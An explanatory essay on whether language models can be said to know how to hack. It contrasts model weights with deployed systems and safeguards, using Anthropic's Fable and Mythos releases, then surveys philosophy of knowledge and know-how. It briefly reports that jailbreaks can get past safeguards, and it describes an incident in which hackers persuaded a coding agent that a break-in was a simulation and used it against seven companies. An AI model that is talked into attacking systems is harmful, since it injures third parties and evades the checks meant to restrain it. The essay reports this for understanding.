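# Do language models know how to hack? What it means to say that an AI system has knowledge or a capability

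## What is being asked when someone asks whether a model knows how to hack?

A large language model is a program that writes text, including working code, by predicting how a given piece of text will continue. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini all run on such models. Software makers use them to find flaws in their own products, and criminals have used them to break into companies. Some people say that a model "knows how to hack", companies and officials tend to speak of its "cyber capabilities", and sceptics answer that it knows nothing and only predicts the next word. They disagree partly because people use the same name for the trained program, the product a company builds around it, and what someone manages to do with that product.

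### Models and the systems built on them

A model reads and writes text in tokens, units about the size of a word or part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, so the answer comes out one token at a time.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers. During training, developers first adjust the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token across an enormous body of text. They then adjust them further using example answers and people's judgements of which answers are better. After that the weights stay fixed. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) explains that a model does not keep learning from its conversations and that its weights are not a table of stored replies. The model's answers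 depend on what training left in the weights and on the text it is currently processing.

Strictly speaking, "model" means only this trained network. Some companies publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter these "open-weights" models. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model.

Most people use a language model only as part of a deployed system, which also includes the company's instructions at the start of each conversation, tools such as a search engine, filters on what goes in and comes out, and rules about who may use what. For longer jobs there is also a scaffold, which is software that runs part of the model's output as commands and adds the results to the text the model reads next. With a scaffold, a model can try something, get an error message and try something else, for as many rounds as its token budget (a cap on how much text it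 may process) allows.

These additions can change results a great deal. Lin cites a test of factual questions on which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, improved by 32.6% to 49.0% when the system looked up relevant documents first, with no change to the model's weights.

Safeguards are measures meant to stop a deployed system from giving harmful help. Developers train some of them into the model's weights, so that the model tends to refuse certain requests, and others are separate filters. As Lin stresses, training changes the same numbers that hold the model's skills, while an operator can often remove a separate filter without retraining anything. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 has both kinds of restriction on political topics. Filters in its official app interrupt or overwrite some answers, and the weights produce refusals or the party line. Because the weights are public, outside groups could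 edit them too, and they report versions that answer the political questions and keep most of the model's other abilities.

### What hacking involves

Hacking, in the sense that worries security people, means getting access to or control over a computer system without the owner's permission. Penetration testers are professionals who use much the same techniques with permission, so a request for help with hacking can look exactly like a request for help with penetration testing.

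Hacking involves several tasks that call for different skills. The attacker has to find a flaw, a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make it do something its makers never intended. (A flaw that the makers do not yet know about is a "zero-day".) Many flaws only crash the program. Turning one into access or control takes an exploit, a program or input built for that purpose. After taking control of one machine, the attacker often still has to learn what else is on the network, obtain further permissions and move between computers to reach something valuable.

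"Can it hack?" has no single answer even for one model on one test, because a model can be good at one part of hacking and poor at another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models reports a test in which the AI company's models had to find a flaw in open-source software and then exploit it. Claude Mythos 5.1 found a flaw in 78.7% of trials and Claude Opus 5 in 79.4%, but Mythos 5.1 took control of the program's execution 17 times and Opus 5 only 4 times.

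Capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges are common security exercises in this field. In a capture-the-flag task, the solver must break into a prepared target to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which testers can let a whole attack run without harming anyone.

### The case of Fable and Mythos

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released two products, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes as "the same underlying model". Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organisations must apply through a verification program to use Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing their technical report in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, considers the difference so slight for most purposes that he calls both "Mythos" and mentions Fable only where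 the safeguards change something.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable's filters block penetration testing and exploit writing. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of the flaws in an Anthropic test built from 1,829 published ones. A member of the public who asks Fable for an exploit will not get its help, which leaves open whether Fable knows how to hack.

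Anthropic described how requests are screened for the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which also shared identical weights. A probe, a small detector, reads the numbers that the model computes while it processes a conversation and flags anything that looks related to hacking. A second model then examines the flagged conversation, and both results determine whether it is blocked. In most of Anthropic's apps, a blocked request to Fable 5.2 goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, which writes the reply. Developers who build on Fable directly have to set up that handover themselves, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

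"Refuses" is therefore a loose word for it, since a person who refuses has considered the request and turned it down. What happens here is closer to a locksmith whose employer screens the calls and passes certain customers to an apprentice. The apprentice's work wouldn't show that the locksmith can't open the door. Models also refuse in the ordinary sense. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, with the more permissive safeguards, still turned down malicious coding requests about as often as the company's other recent models did. Those refusals come from the model and would occur without any filter. But they show what the model tends to do (its propensity), not whether it could do what was asked.

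If "Fable" means the model, any evidence that Mythos 5.2 can write exploits is also evidence that Fable 5.2 can, because they share the same weights. When a vetted organisation gets access to Mythos, Anthropic relaxes some restrictions around the network without training anything new into it. Likewise, if an outsider got an exploit through a "jailbreak", a way of wording or staging requests that gets past the safeguards, the exploit would come from the existing weights.

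If "Fable" means the deployed system, the answer is different. Anthropic found that the filters fired consistently across all its hacking tests of Fable 5.1, so the product performed almost identically to Opus 4.8. It concluded in September that Fable gives no more help with hacking than that older model. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's June announcement of the first pair, warned that without safeguards Fable's abilities in areas like cybersecurity "could be misused to cause serious damage". That warning is compatible with the September finding because it concerns what the weights make possible, not what a customer receives.

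Press coverage contains the same ambiguity. In June, Schenck (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's too-scary-to-release AI hacking tool is actually coming out* that the public Fable 5 "won't find your zero-days". That could mean that the model cannot find them, that it declines to, or that Anthropic does not let it. Only the last was true, and it soon stopped being true, because from version 5.1 on Anthropic allowed all users to search source code for flaws. A company can change what it lets a model do with any release, whether or not the model's abilities change.

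Outside testers had to decide which system a score describes. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Vals AI saw Fable 5 refuse nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. It published two sets of scores, one that counted the replies from the substitute model, Opus 4.8, and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Another firm, Artificial Analysis, counted the substitute's replies, so its results combine two models under one name. None of these numbers is wrong, but none measures how well the Fable model hacks. For the 5.2 pair, Anthropic reports hacking scores only under the name Mythos. On one science test it lists scores under both names, 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos, a gap that could come from diverted requests or from variation between runs.

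Third, "can it hack?" might be about the person using the model. The best-known evidence on this comes from medicine. Lin describes a 2024 randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnosis than doctors with conventional resources, a difference too small to be statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources, so the doctors who had access to it mostly failed to benefit from its ability. In a later trial, the doctor and the AI assessed each case separately and the AI then combined the two assessments. Accuracy rose to between 82% and 85%, against 75% with conventional resources. Hacking differs from diagnosis in that a model that can run commands through a scaffold leaves less for its user to get wrong. Still, a novice with Mythos might not notice that the model is pursuing an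 approach that won't work, while an experienced tester with Fable could have it search source code for flaws and then write the exploit themselves.

Users can also change what the system does. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) describes an attack in August 2026 in which hackers persuaded the AI agent in Cursor, a programming tool, that a break-in was only a simulation, and then used the agent against seven companies. A user who had openly asked for help with a crime might not have got it. What a person can do with a system therefore depends partly on what they know, including how to ask.

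### What people still disagree about

Two people who accept everything above about Fable can still disagree, and they can easily mistake several disagreements for one.

They may disagree about the word "know". One of them might accept that the weights can produce working exploits but deny that the model knows anything, arguing that knowing requires beliefs, understanding, or some contact with the world that a text predictor lacks. Lin takes a middle position, holding that current models have functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, but lack unified beliefs and human-like understanding. On that view, it is a mistake either to dismiss a model's competence because it works by predicting tokens or to infer a mind from that competence. No score on a hacking test could settle this dispute, since both sides can accept the score.

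Evaluators also disagree in practice about how to test ability. Lin argues that they should test the deployed configuration and specify its prompts, tools and settings, because a claim about a capability means little without them. Anthropic runs its hacking tests with the safeguards off because it considers the underlying model most important for judging risk. The two positions are closer than they sound, because even a test without safeguards needs a scaffold and a budget, and the tester has to report both. But the two approaches would give Fable different scores. It is harder to say how much a failed test proves, since the testers may not have found the right way to get the model to do the task.

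People also dispute whether any of this matters for risk. The deployed system matters most for what the general public can do today, and Anthropic's finding about Fable 5.1 offers some reassurance there. For stolen weights or jailbreaks, the model itself matters more, because either could give outsiders access to abilities that the safeguards normally block. Anthropic calls jailbreaking its safeguards extremely difficult but not impossible. It also says that other developers train their own models on Claude's output on an industrial scale, which can copy the abilities without the safeguards. A security official could weigh all of these dangers without deciding whether "know" is the right word. The official would lose something by dropping the word only if calling something knowledge helps to predict what a model will do on an untested target.

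## Does it make sense to say that a language model knows anything?

Whether it makes sense to say that a language model knows something depends on what knowing requires. Suppose a model points to a line in a program and correctly writes that the line would let an outsider read other customers' files. A human tester who wrote the same sentence would normally know that the program has a flaw. Someone who picked the line at random and happened to be right would not, so knowing takes more than being right. Philosophers have several proposals for what else it takes, and people who argue about language models often have different ones in mind.

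### What knowing would take

On the traditional account, a person knows something if they believe it, it is true, and they have a good reason for believing it. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar et al., 2024) compares this account with four others and tries to work out what each would mean for a language model. One doesn't require a good reason, but the belief has to fit with everything that follows from it. Another, which the paper takes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, requires only that the belief lead to correct predictions on related matters most of the time. A "virtue" account counts a true belief as knowledge if the believer reached it by aiming at the truth and not by accident. The last is Timothy Williamson's view that knowledge can't be broken down into simpler parts. The paper finds little use for it here, since the easiest way to apply it is to say that a model knows whatever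 it states.

The researchers tested the definitions on a small open-weights model, Llama 3 8B, using the fact that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that platypuses are mammals, but also that they lay eggs and that mammals do not, which together contradict its first answer. On the strict account of belief, then, it doesn't know that platypuses are mammals. On Austin's account it does, because "mammals don't lay eggs" is right nearly every time. When asked to explain step by step, the model listed the features of mammals, noted that the platypus lacks some of them, and still reached the right conclusion, which the researchers accepted as a justification. People who agree about what the model answered could therefore still disagree about whether it knows the fact, because they define knowledge differently.

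Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and 36% computer scientists. The virtue account did well with both groups: 62% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists agreed with it. The traditional account won over 57% of the computer scientists and 47% of the philosophers. Sixty per cent of the philosophers rejected Austin's account, although it is close to the way machine-learning researchers test models in practice. (The questionnaire used the word "useful" for it, which may have put some people off.)

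When the researchers asked whether language models know anything now, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes. Among the computer scientists, 34% said yes and 31% said no, and the rest were undecided or unhappy with the question. More people, 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists, said that a model could know something in theory. Only 22% of the philosophers denied that anything non-human can know things, so their doubts were mostly about language models in particular. There were roughly 53 philosophers and 38 computer scientists, so one person's answer changes a percentage by two or three points, and everyone was judging models from 2024 or earlier.

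### The case against saying it

Some critics think this vocabulary does harm however people define it. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Nanna Inie studies people's use of technology at the IT University of Copenhagen. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), they object to verbs such as "think" and "understand" and nouns such as "reasoning" and "skills" because these words present an automated system as something like a person. The computer scientist Drew McDermott made a similar complaint in 1976, when he wrote that a programmer who names the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what still needs to be shown. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 understands anything.

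Bender and Inie are also concerned about responsibility. "ChatGPT helps the students" has a program as its subject when it should have a person, and it leaves out the people who built the program and the people who use it. They would rather describe what somebody uses a system to do. They prefer "good for" to "good at", which suggests that the system has skills, and they would speak of functionalities that serve people's purposes rather than the system's capabilities. Similarly, describing the August attack through the programming tool Cursor as "An AI agent attacked seven companies" leaves out the hackers who tricked the agent into it and the company that sells the tool.

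This seems right as advice about describing who did what, but it is less effective at doing away with what security people mean by a capability. A hospital may want to know what would happen if somebody used a model to attack its network, before anyone has tried. Calling the model "good for breaking into networks like this one" answers that question only if some stable property of the model makes it good for that. Bender and Inie can accept that such a property exists, but they refuse to describe it in words that people use for minds. They also say that even flawless performance of a task that people associate with intelligence would not make a system intelligent.

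In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Murray Shanahan (2022) of Imperial College London argues that a language model predicts which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human writing. A model continues "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong" in the same way that it continues "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star", or completes a sentence about Frodo Baggins returning to the Shire. A person would recognise these as a fact, a nursery rhyme and a piece of fiction, but Shanahan argues that to the model they don't differ in kind. In his view, knowing that "Burundi" tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is therefore different from knowing that Burundi lies south of Rwanda. The rhyme illustrates the difference, because "little" does tend to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but "twinkle twinkle little" doesn't state anything that a person or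 a model could know.

Shanahan allows that a model contains knowledge in the sense that an encyclopaedia does. There is also no harm in saying that a phone thinks it is in the car park. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, predicting what a thing will do by treating it as if it were a rational agent. In Shanahan's view, though, the bare model cannot check its words against the world. Having beliefs about the world requires being able to revise them in light of evidence from the world, and a network that only continues text receives no such evidence.

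That argument is about the bare model. Shanahan is more hesitant about the larger system built around it, where he thinks the question at least makes sense. In his view, a simple chatbot still has no beliefs, but the case for saying that a system has them is stronger if it regularly consults a reliable reference work and corrects itself. A system that describes pictures might write "dog" because of a kennel in the photograph, so its words may not be connected with the dog. In a robot called SayCan, a language model suggested actions and a separate module judged from the robot's sensors which of them were possible. Even there, Shanahan thinks a wise engineer might hesitate to say that the robot understood its situation, especially if it could do only a few simple things in a controlled setting. He does not rule out that some system built on a language model could have beliefs.

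A more radical view denies that the text models produce means anything. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if someone produces them with certain intentions, and that language models can't have those intentions. They support the claim about words with an example. Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she thinks she sees the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. They expect most people to judge that Sita has said something false, even though her listeners would naturally hear a true sentence, and they conclude that her intention determines what she said.

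They think this holds for all words, since sounds and marks could mean anything, and "boot" means a part of a car only if the speaker is relying on a particular set of conventions. The intentions needn't be conscious. Sita only needs to have a concept of the animal that leads her to say "bat".

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model has nothing like that. Tokens often don't match units of meaning, and the network works only on numbers that stand for tokens. Researchers train the same kind of network on protein sequences and brain scans, and nothing in it indicates which of these its numbers encode. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that "bat" gets the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever kind of bat it is, but this is true only where the word enters the network. Later layers mix in information from the surrounding words, so the numbers that go into the model's prediction differ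 between a passage about caves and one about cricket. They can still make the more general argument that any set of numbers allows many interpretations. But the firing of Sita's neurons seems to allow many interpretations too, and what singles out one of them is just as contested.

Other philosophers have replied that a speaker can borrow a meaning. Suppose Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it. Her claim is false, because Gödel proved it, but it is still about Peano, even though she believes nothing else about him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model could refer to Peano in the same way, because the text it learned from has a history of meaningful use. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a meaning requires an intention to borrow it. They cite Saul Kripke's example of someone who hears the name Napoleon and gives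 it to a pet aardvark. When that person uses the name for the pet, they are no longer talking about the emperor.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't deny that people learn things from chatbots. If an ant crawling across the sand happened to trace the sentence about the bat, a passer-by would read it as English and might still agree that the trail itself meant nothing. Readers of a chatbot's answer similarly supply what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call "ersatz meaning", choosing the reading most likely to teach them something.

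### The case for saying it

People who are willing to say that models know things often base this on the models' behaviour. Shanahan treats the intentional stance, in which we describe a system as if it had beliefs and desires, as convenient shorthand. Interpretationists go further and hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if, and only if, we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them.

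Smolin and Wilder (2026) turned this idea into an experiment in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three fields. In the first, the model read a patient's details and judged whether to test for chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the record of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly the werewolf. In the third, it read about two versions of a social science experiment and predicted which would produce the higher average result.

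For every case, a model answered 16 separate prompts. It gave a probability as a number in one, chose among five graded answers in two, and made a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to vote a player out, in the other 13. Twelve of those 13 prompts included a threshold or payoffs for the decision. For example, the model might be told to act if the probability was above a third, that missing a real case would be twice as bad as a false alarm, or that it could take a bet that wins two points or loses one. These all imply the same rule for anyone who wants the best average result. In general, a bet that wins r points or loses one is worth taking when the probability is above 1/(r + 1), which is 33.3% for r = 2 and 5% for r = 19.

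Smolin and Wilder then asked whether one number for each case, which they called z, could account for all 16 answers. It lies between 0 and 1 and stands for how strongly the model "believes" that, say, this player is the werewolf. For a yes-or-no decision they assumed that

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z, with β greater than 0.

(The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p).) α and β depend on the prompt but are the same for every case. Together they determine how sure the model has to be before it tends to say yes, and β determines how sharply it switches. The formula is deliberately restrictive, in that a stronger belief always has to make "yes" more likely. With a flexible enough formula, a single number could encode any behaviour, and a good fit would not be evidence of anything.

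Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on some of the cases. On new cases, they worked out z, a single number for each case, from part of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest, for example predicting the decisions from the stated probabilities. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions were far worse for weaker models. For the best models, they also held up when Smolin and Wilder left a field, or a way of presenting the decision, out of the fitting. Adding a second number for each case did not detectably improve the predictions. Weak models often needed to be surer before acting when the decision was presented as a bet, but the strongest models hardly showed this tendency.

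This is good evidence that strong models behave as if they had degrees of belief, at least in one-off decisions about a yes-or-no question. It is weaker evidence of knowledge, since a model could be perfectly consistent about a patient and still be wrong. Smolin and Wilder also grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still refuse to call z a belief. And z depends on more than the weights. They had two of the models reason about the same case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each stretch of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers within a case depended on which stretch of reasoning preceded them, so a belief may belong more to one conversation than to the model.

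In *From task structures to world models* (2023), the psychologist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul, both at Yale, define a kind of knowledge by what a system can do, leaving belief aside. They say that a model has "instrumental knowledge" if it responds well enough to a wide enough range of prompts. They explain how learning to predict text could lead to it. A model can better predict what follows "TL;DR" if it works out that a summary is due, so it learns to recognise which task a text sets and to continue accordingly.

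Yildirim and Paul contrast this with "worldly" knowledge, which draws on a world model, an inner representation that preserves the structure of what it represents. People know that it is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball because they can picture how such things move. When Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4 which was easier, it answered correctly ten times out of ten. When they replaced "ball" and "box" with "sphere" and "cube", it answered wrongly eight times out of ten. They suggest it may have been comparing how plausible the phrases sounded, which works better for common wordings than for rare ones.

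Yildirim and Paul don't rule out worldly knowledge in models. In one experiment, researchers trained a small language model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, using records of random games. They could read the state of the whole board from the network's inner activity, and when they altered this inner board, the predicted moves changed to match. But the training took more than a million examples for an eight-by-eight board. In models trained on ordinary text, the match between inner structure and something as simple as the arrangement of colours was weak, with a correlation of about 0.2 in one study. Yildirim and Paul expected that in most realistic settings models would have instrumental knowledge with only partial worldly knowledge behind it.

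Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything*, reply that attributing instrumental knowledge to language models treats them as agents when they are only models. The standard for instrumental knowledge can also seem too low. If "knows" means only "does well across a wide range of tasks", then a model that does well on a wide range of hacking tests knows how to hack by definition, and the word adds nothing to the scores.

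In *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), Céline Budding, a philosopher at Eindhoven University of Technology, uses a standard for knowledge that requires more than good test scores but not a human mind. Budding starts from work by the philosopher Martin Davies (1990), who described tacit knowledge as a middle case between explicit knowledge and merely behaving as if following a rule. A program has explicit knowledge if, for example, it looks up a database entry stating that Paris is the capital of France when someone asks. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if the rule isn't written down anywhere but a single inner mechanism produces all the behaviour that the rule describes.

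For example, a network might correctly complete many sentences that depend on the Eiffel Tower being in Paris. It has tacit knowledge of the tower's location if the same inner cause produces all these answers, but not if it has memorised each sentence separately. The answers may look the same in both cases, but an experimenter can tell the cases apart by intervening on the network. Changing a shared cause changes all the related answers at once, while changing one memorised sentence leaves the others alone.

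Davies thought that neural networks could not meet this standard because they represent a word such as "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so there is no fixed feature for a common mechanism to respond to. Budding replies that language models place words with similar meanings close together in their internal space, and that this closeness is enough to meet the standard.

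The main evidence is a 2022 experiment by Meng and colleagues. They located the part of a language model that seemed to matter most when it completed a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in", and altered that part so that the model named a different city. The model also gave the new answer to paraphrases of the sentence. After an edit that placed the tower in Berlin, it wrote that a visitor walking there would pass the Brandenburg Gate. Its answers about unrelated facts mostly stayed the same.

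The experiment is weaker evidence than it seems. Some edits failed to spread and others disturbed unrelated facts. Another team repeated the work and found that editing other parts of the network worked about as well, so the method may not find where a fact is stored, if it is stored in one place at all. Budding calls the evidence preliminary and leaves open whether tacit knowledge is knowledge in any stronger sense. Applying her test to hacking would mean checking whether a model that recognises one kind of programming mistake in many different programs does so through a shared mechanism. A model that had only stored many published examples might do equally well until it was given a program unlike any of them.

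### Training on text, and failing on small changes

Sceptics often argue that a language model's impressive behaviour can be explained without knowledge, because developers only trained the model to predict text or because it fails when someone slightly changes the task. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines both arguments and concludes that neither is decisive. Two of its four authors work at Google, which sells language models, though this doesn't affect whether their argument is sound. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces the dispute over whether models have human-like capacities or only do shallow pattern matching to deep disagreements about what language and cognition are.

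Saying that a language model only predicts the next word doesn't usually rule out that it knows arithmetic, because both descriptions can be true. People accept that someone reached for a glass because of thirst and also because certain neurons fired. Predicting the next token is also a very broad description. After "2 + 2 =", it is an arithmetic problem, and after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", it is a simple logic problem. The fact that a model was trained on prediction doesn't settle whether it learned to solve these problems or found some way around them.

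Grzankowski and colleagues say that where the explanations do compete, the sceptic's has to be better, and that it tends to be simpler but uninformative. "It predicts tokens" fits whatever the model does, right or wrong, so it doesn't help us guess what the model will do next. "It understands what other people believe" does help, because it implies that the model will succeed on other tasks that need the same ability.

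The argument works better for some mental states than for others. Human writing is full of descriptions of pain, so a model trained on it would write about pain whether or not it felt any. In that case, training is plausibly the whole explanation, as Grzankowski and colleagues accept. Arithmetic is different because the training text can't contain every sum. To predict the right answer to a new sum, a model needs some way to work it out.

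Bender and other co-authors went further in 2021, arguing that a language model can't have any model of the reader's state of mind because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that learning to predict what people write, and then learning which answers people prefer, could well teach a network something about what people think and want. Experiments are needed to find out whether it did. The sceptic also has to show that understanding requires a history of shared conversation, but there is no settled science of understanding to draw on.

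The argument from failure is the more useful one in practice. Suppose a student does well on a tutor's arithmetic tests and no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor will suspect cheating or memorised answers. In the same way, a model that solves a puzzle and fails when the names change probably hadn't understood the puzzle. Grzankowski and colleagues agree with the principle but list reasons why a failure may have some other cause:

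- Language models have famously miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". The model receives the word in chunks, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", and never sees the letters directly, so the mistake is closer to bad eyesight than to bad reasoning.
- People make systematic mistakes too. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two" without noticing that the story is about Noah. A model that gives the stock answer to an old riddle about a surgeon, even when the wording has changed so that the answer no longer fits, may be doing something similar.
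- It is hard to say how new a test has to be. Changing the names in a puzzle is a small change, but no one has a rule for how large the change must be before success stops looking like memory.
- Human beliefs come with features that may not be essential to belief, such as the discomfort people feel when evidence goes against them. A sceptic has to say which differences from people matter.

These points show only that a model might have an ability despite failing a test of it, not that it does. GPT-4's trouble with spheres and cubes is hard to attribute to tokens, since it could read both words. Yildirim and Paul's explanation, that it was comparing phrases, is at least as good as any that assumes it understands how balls behave.

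Grzankowski and colleagues call their position modest inflationism. They accept attributing beliefs, desires and knowledge to models when those words are used in an undemanding sense, for instance to mean an inner state that has content and plays the right part in causing behaviour. They are much more cautious about consciousness. They admit that the undemanding account may be false of human belief, in which case meeting its conditions might seem to show only that models satisfy an invented definition. They answer that such a state would still be a real, simple kind of mental state, even if human belief involves more. This answer will persuade people who already think that simple mental states exist.

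### What changes when the output is an exploit

When a model answers a question about Burundi, bats or platypuses in English, the person judging the answer also helps to make sense of it, and a generous reader can find insight in a vague essay. But a computer runs an exploit exactly as written, and the exploit either takes control of the attacked program or doesn't. Similarly, the solver in a capture-the-flag task either gets the flag or fails.

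Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say that a model's essay teaches us something because we pick the most helpful reading of it. That can't explain why an exploit works, because a processor doesn't pick readings. They can still hold that the exploit, taken as an utterance, means nothing, since an ant's trail that happened to spell out working code would also run if somebody typed it in. But when a model, unlike an ant, writes working exploits again and again for different targets, as Mythos 5.1 did in Anthropic's exploit test, whether its words have meaning has little bearing on what it can do.

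Code also causes trouble for another of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's arguments. To show that models respond only to the form of language, they imagine a community whose language looks just like English but means something very different. They argue that a model trained on this community's writings would end up with the same weights and give the same answers as one trained on English. But if two programming languages had commands that looked the same but did different things when run, an exploit written for one would fail in the other. A model working through a scaffold would then get back different error messages and go on to write something different, so its output does depend on what the code does.

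A similar answer partly meets Shanahan's demand for contact with the world. When a model sends a command through a scaffold, the reply depends on what is on the machine, and if it shows that the suspected flaw isn't there, the system can adjust its next command. This looks a good deal like revising a belief in the light of evidence, and it goes well beyond the case of a robot with a few simple actions. But the whole system does the revising, and the model's weights don't change. If there is a belief that this particular server is open to attack, it lasts only as long as the text the model is working on. Shanahan could add, correctly, that nothing here resembles the way people learn a language among other people in a shared world.

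A working exploit shows that the claim "this program has a flaw" is true, and it is about as good a reason to believe the claim as a human tester could give. The traditional account of knowledge also requires belief. Smolin and Wilder's method could help determine whether a model has that belief if someone applied it to judgements about flaws. People who favour the virtue account will still ask whether the model aims at the truth, which a successful break-in doesn't show.

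A successful hack doesn't answer Bender and Inie's objection, since they never claimed that such systems don't work. If anything, it strengthens their point about responsibility, because somebody chose the target. One success also doesn't answer the argument from failure, no matter how well a machine has checked it. The model may fail on the next target, and if someone had already published the flaw, the details may have been in its training data.

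Verifiable success isn't enough for knowledge. Security testers have long used fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of malformed inputs until something crashes. Fuzzers find real flaws, and anyone can see the crash, but nobody says that a fuzzer knows anything. A model that finds a flaw may also be able to explain it, suggest a repair and recognise the same mistake in quite different code. Those abilities would cover the range of tasks that Yildirim and Paul require, and if a shared mechanism produces them, Budding could say that the model has tacit knowledge of the flaw. Whether turning a flaw into an exploit takes that kind of knowledge, or only a skill, is a separate question.

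## Is knowing how to hack a matter of facts or of ability?

A model may correctly identify a flaw in a program, and even explain it well, without being able to exploit it. Philosophers call knowledge of facts "knowledge-that" and knowledge of how to do something "know-how". They have argued for about eighty years over whether know-how is a separate kind of knowledge or consists of knowing the right facts. People who test models face a practical version of this question, since they can ask a model about hacking or give it something to hack.

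### Ryle's regress

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Gilbert Ryle (1946) attacked the idea that people act skilfully by first considering some truth or rule and then applying it, and he called those who believed this intellectualists. He imagined a strong chess player who tells a weak one every rule, tactic and trick. The weak player learns them all by heart and may still play badly, because he doesn't see which one fits the position, or sees it and can't use it.

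An intellectualist might answer that the weak player needs more facts, about when each maxim applies. Ryle replied that this leads to an infinite regress. Applied to a security tester, his argument goes as follows:

1. A tester does something skilfully, say by picking the part of a program most likely to contain a flaw.
2. According to the intellectualist, this was skilful because the tester first considered a suitable rule, such as "start with the parts that handle input from strangers".
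3. Considering rules is itself something that people do well or badly. The tester could have thought of a useless rule, or of the right one at the wrong moment.
4. So the tester must first have considered another rule, about which rules to consider.
5. Considering that rule well takes skill too, so it needs yet another rule before it, and the tester never gets to start.

If every skilled act required considering a rule first, nobody could get started, which Ryle compared to a world where nobody can get a loan because nobody has any money. Testers do get started, so at least some skilled acts can't depend on considering a rule first. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, makes the same point with an instruction manual. Following the manual requires knowing what a screwdriver is and how to use one, and if all skill came from instructions, we would need further instructions for applying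 the manual.

Ryle took another version from Lewis Carroll. A pupil accepts the premises of an argument but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher gets him to accept one more statement, that if the premises are true then so is the conclusion. He accepts that too, but still doesn't see it. More statements won't help, because he lacks the ability to draw the conclusion.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, which can look like the intellectualist's picture of skill. Ryle's argument implies that this reasoning can't be the whole source of the model's skill, since a model can also reason well or badly.

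Ryle held that people show know-how in what they do. Someone can know enough about driving to teach it well and still drive badly, and a clever cook may never have considered a general rule about cooking. But Ryle didn't count every reliable performance as know-how. A trainer can drill a circus seal to do complicated tricks, but Ryle speaks of a skill only when the learner, like a recruit learning to shoot and read maps, also learns what mistakes are and how to correct them. Small (2017), in *Ryle on the Explanatory Role of Knowledge How*, argues that later writers misread Ryle as saying that know-how is just ability. In Small's reading, Ryle mainly wanted to explain what makes an action intelligent, and his answer lies somewhere between that view and intellectualism.

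The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes several ways to resist the regress. The most common is to say that only intentional actions require know-how, so a clown who tumbles on purpose uses it but a person who tumbles by accident doesn't. A driver who brakes at a red light uses the knowledge that the light is red without deliberately considering it, so the driver needs no earlier rule and the regress stops. Ryle's defenders answer that people can do things intelligently without intending to, such as remembering to check the blind spot when reversing. Intellectualists also argue that if using a fact always required further know-how, then using know-how should require further know-how too, and Ryle would face his own regress.

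Jason Stanley, the best-known recent intellectualist, argued in a 2011 book that automatic mechanisms apply what a person knows, so nobody has to choose a rule each time. *Problems with Intellectualism* replies that automatic mechanisms can't explain skilful action. The dispute has moved from whether people consult rules to what explains skilful action when they don't. The regress does seem to show that skilled people needn't think of a rule whenever they act, but skill could still be made of factual knowledge, because people can act on a fact without stopping to think about it.

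### Know-how as knowledge of a way

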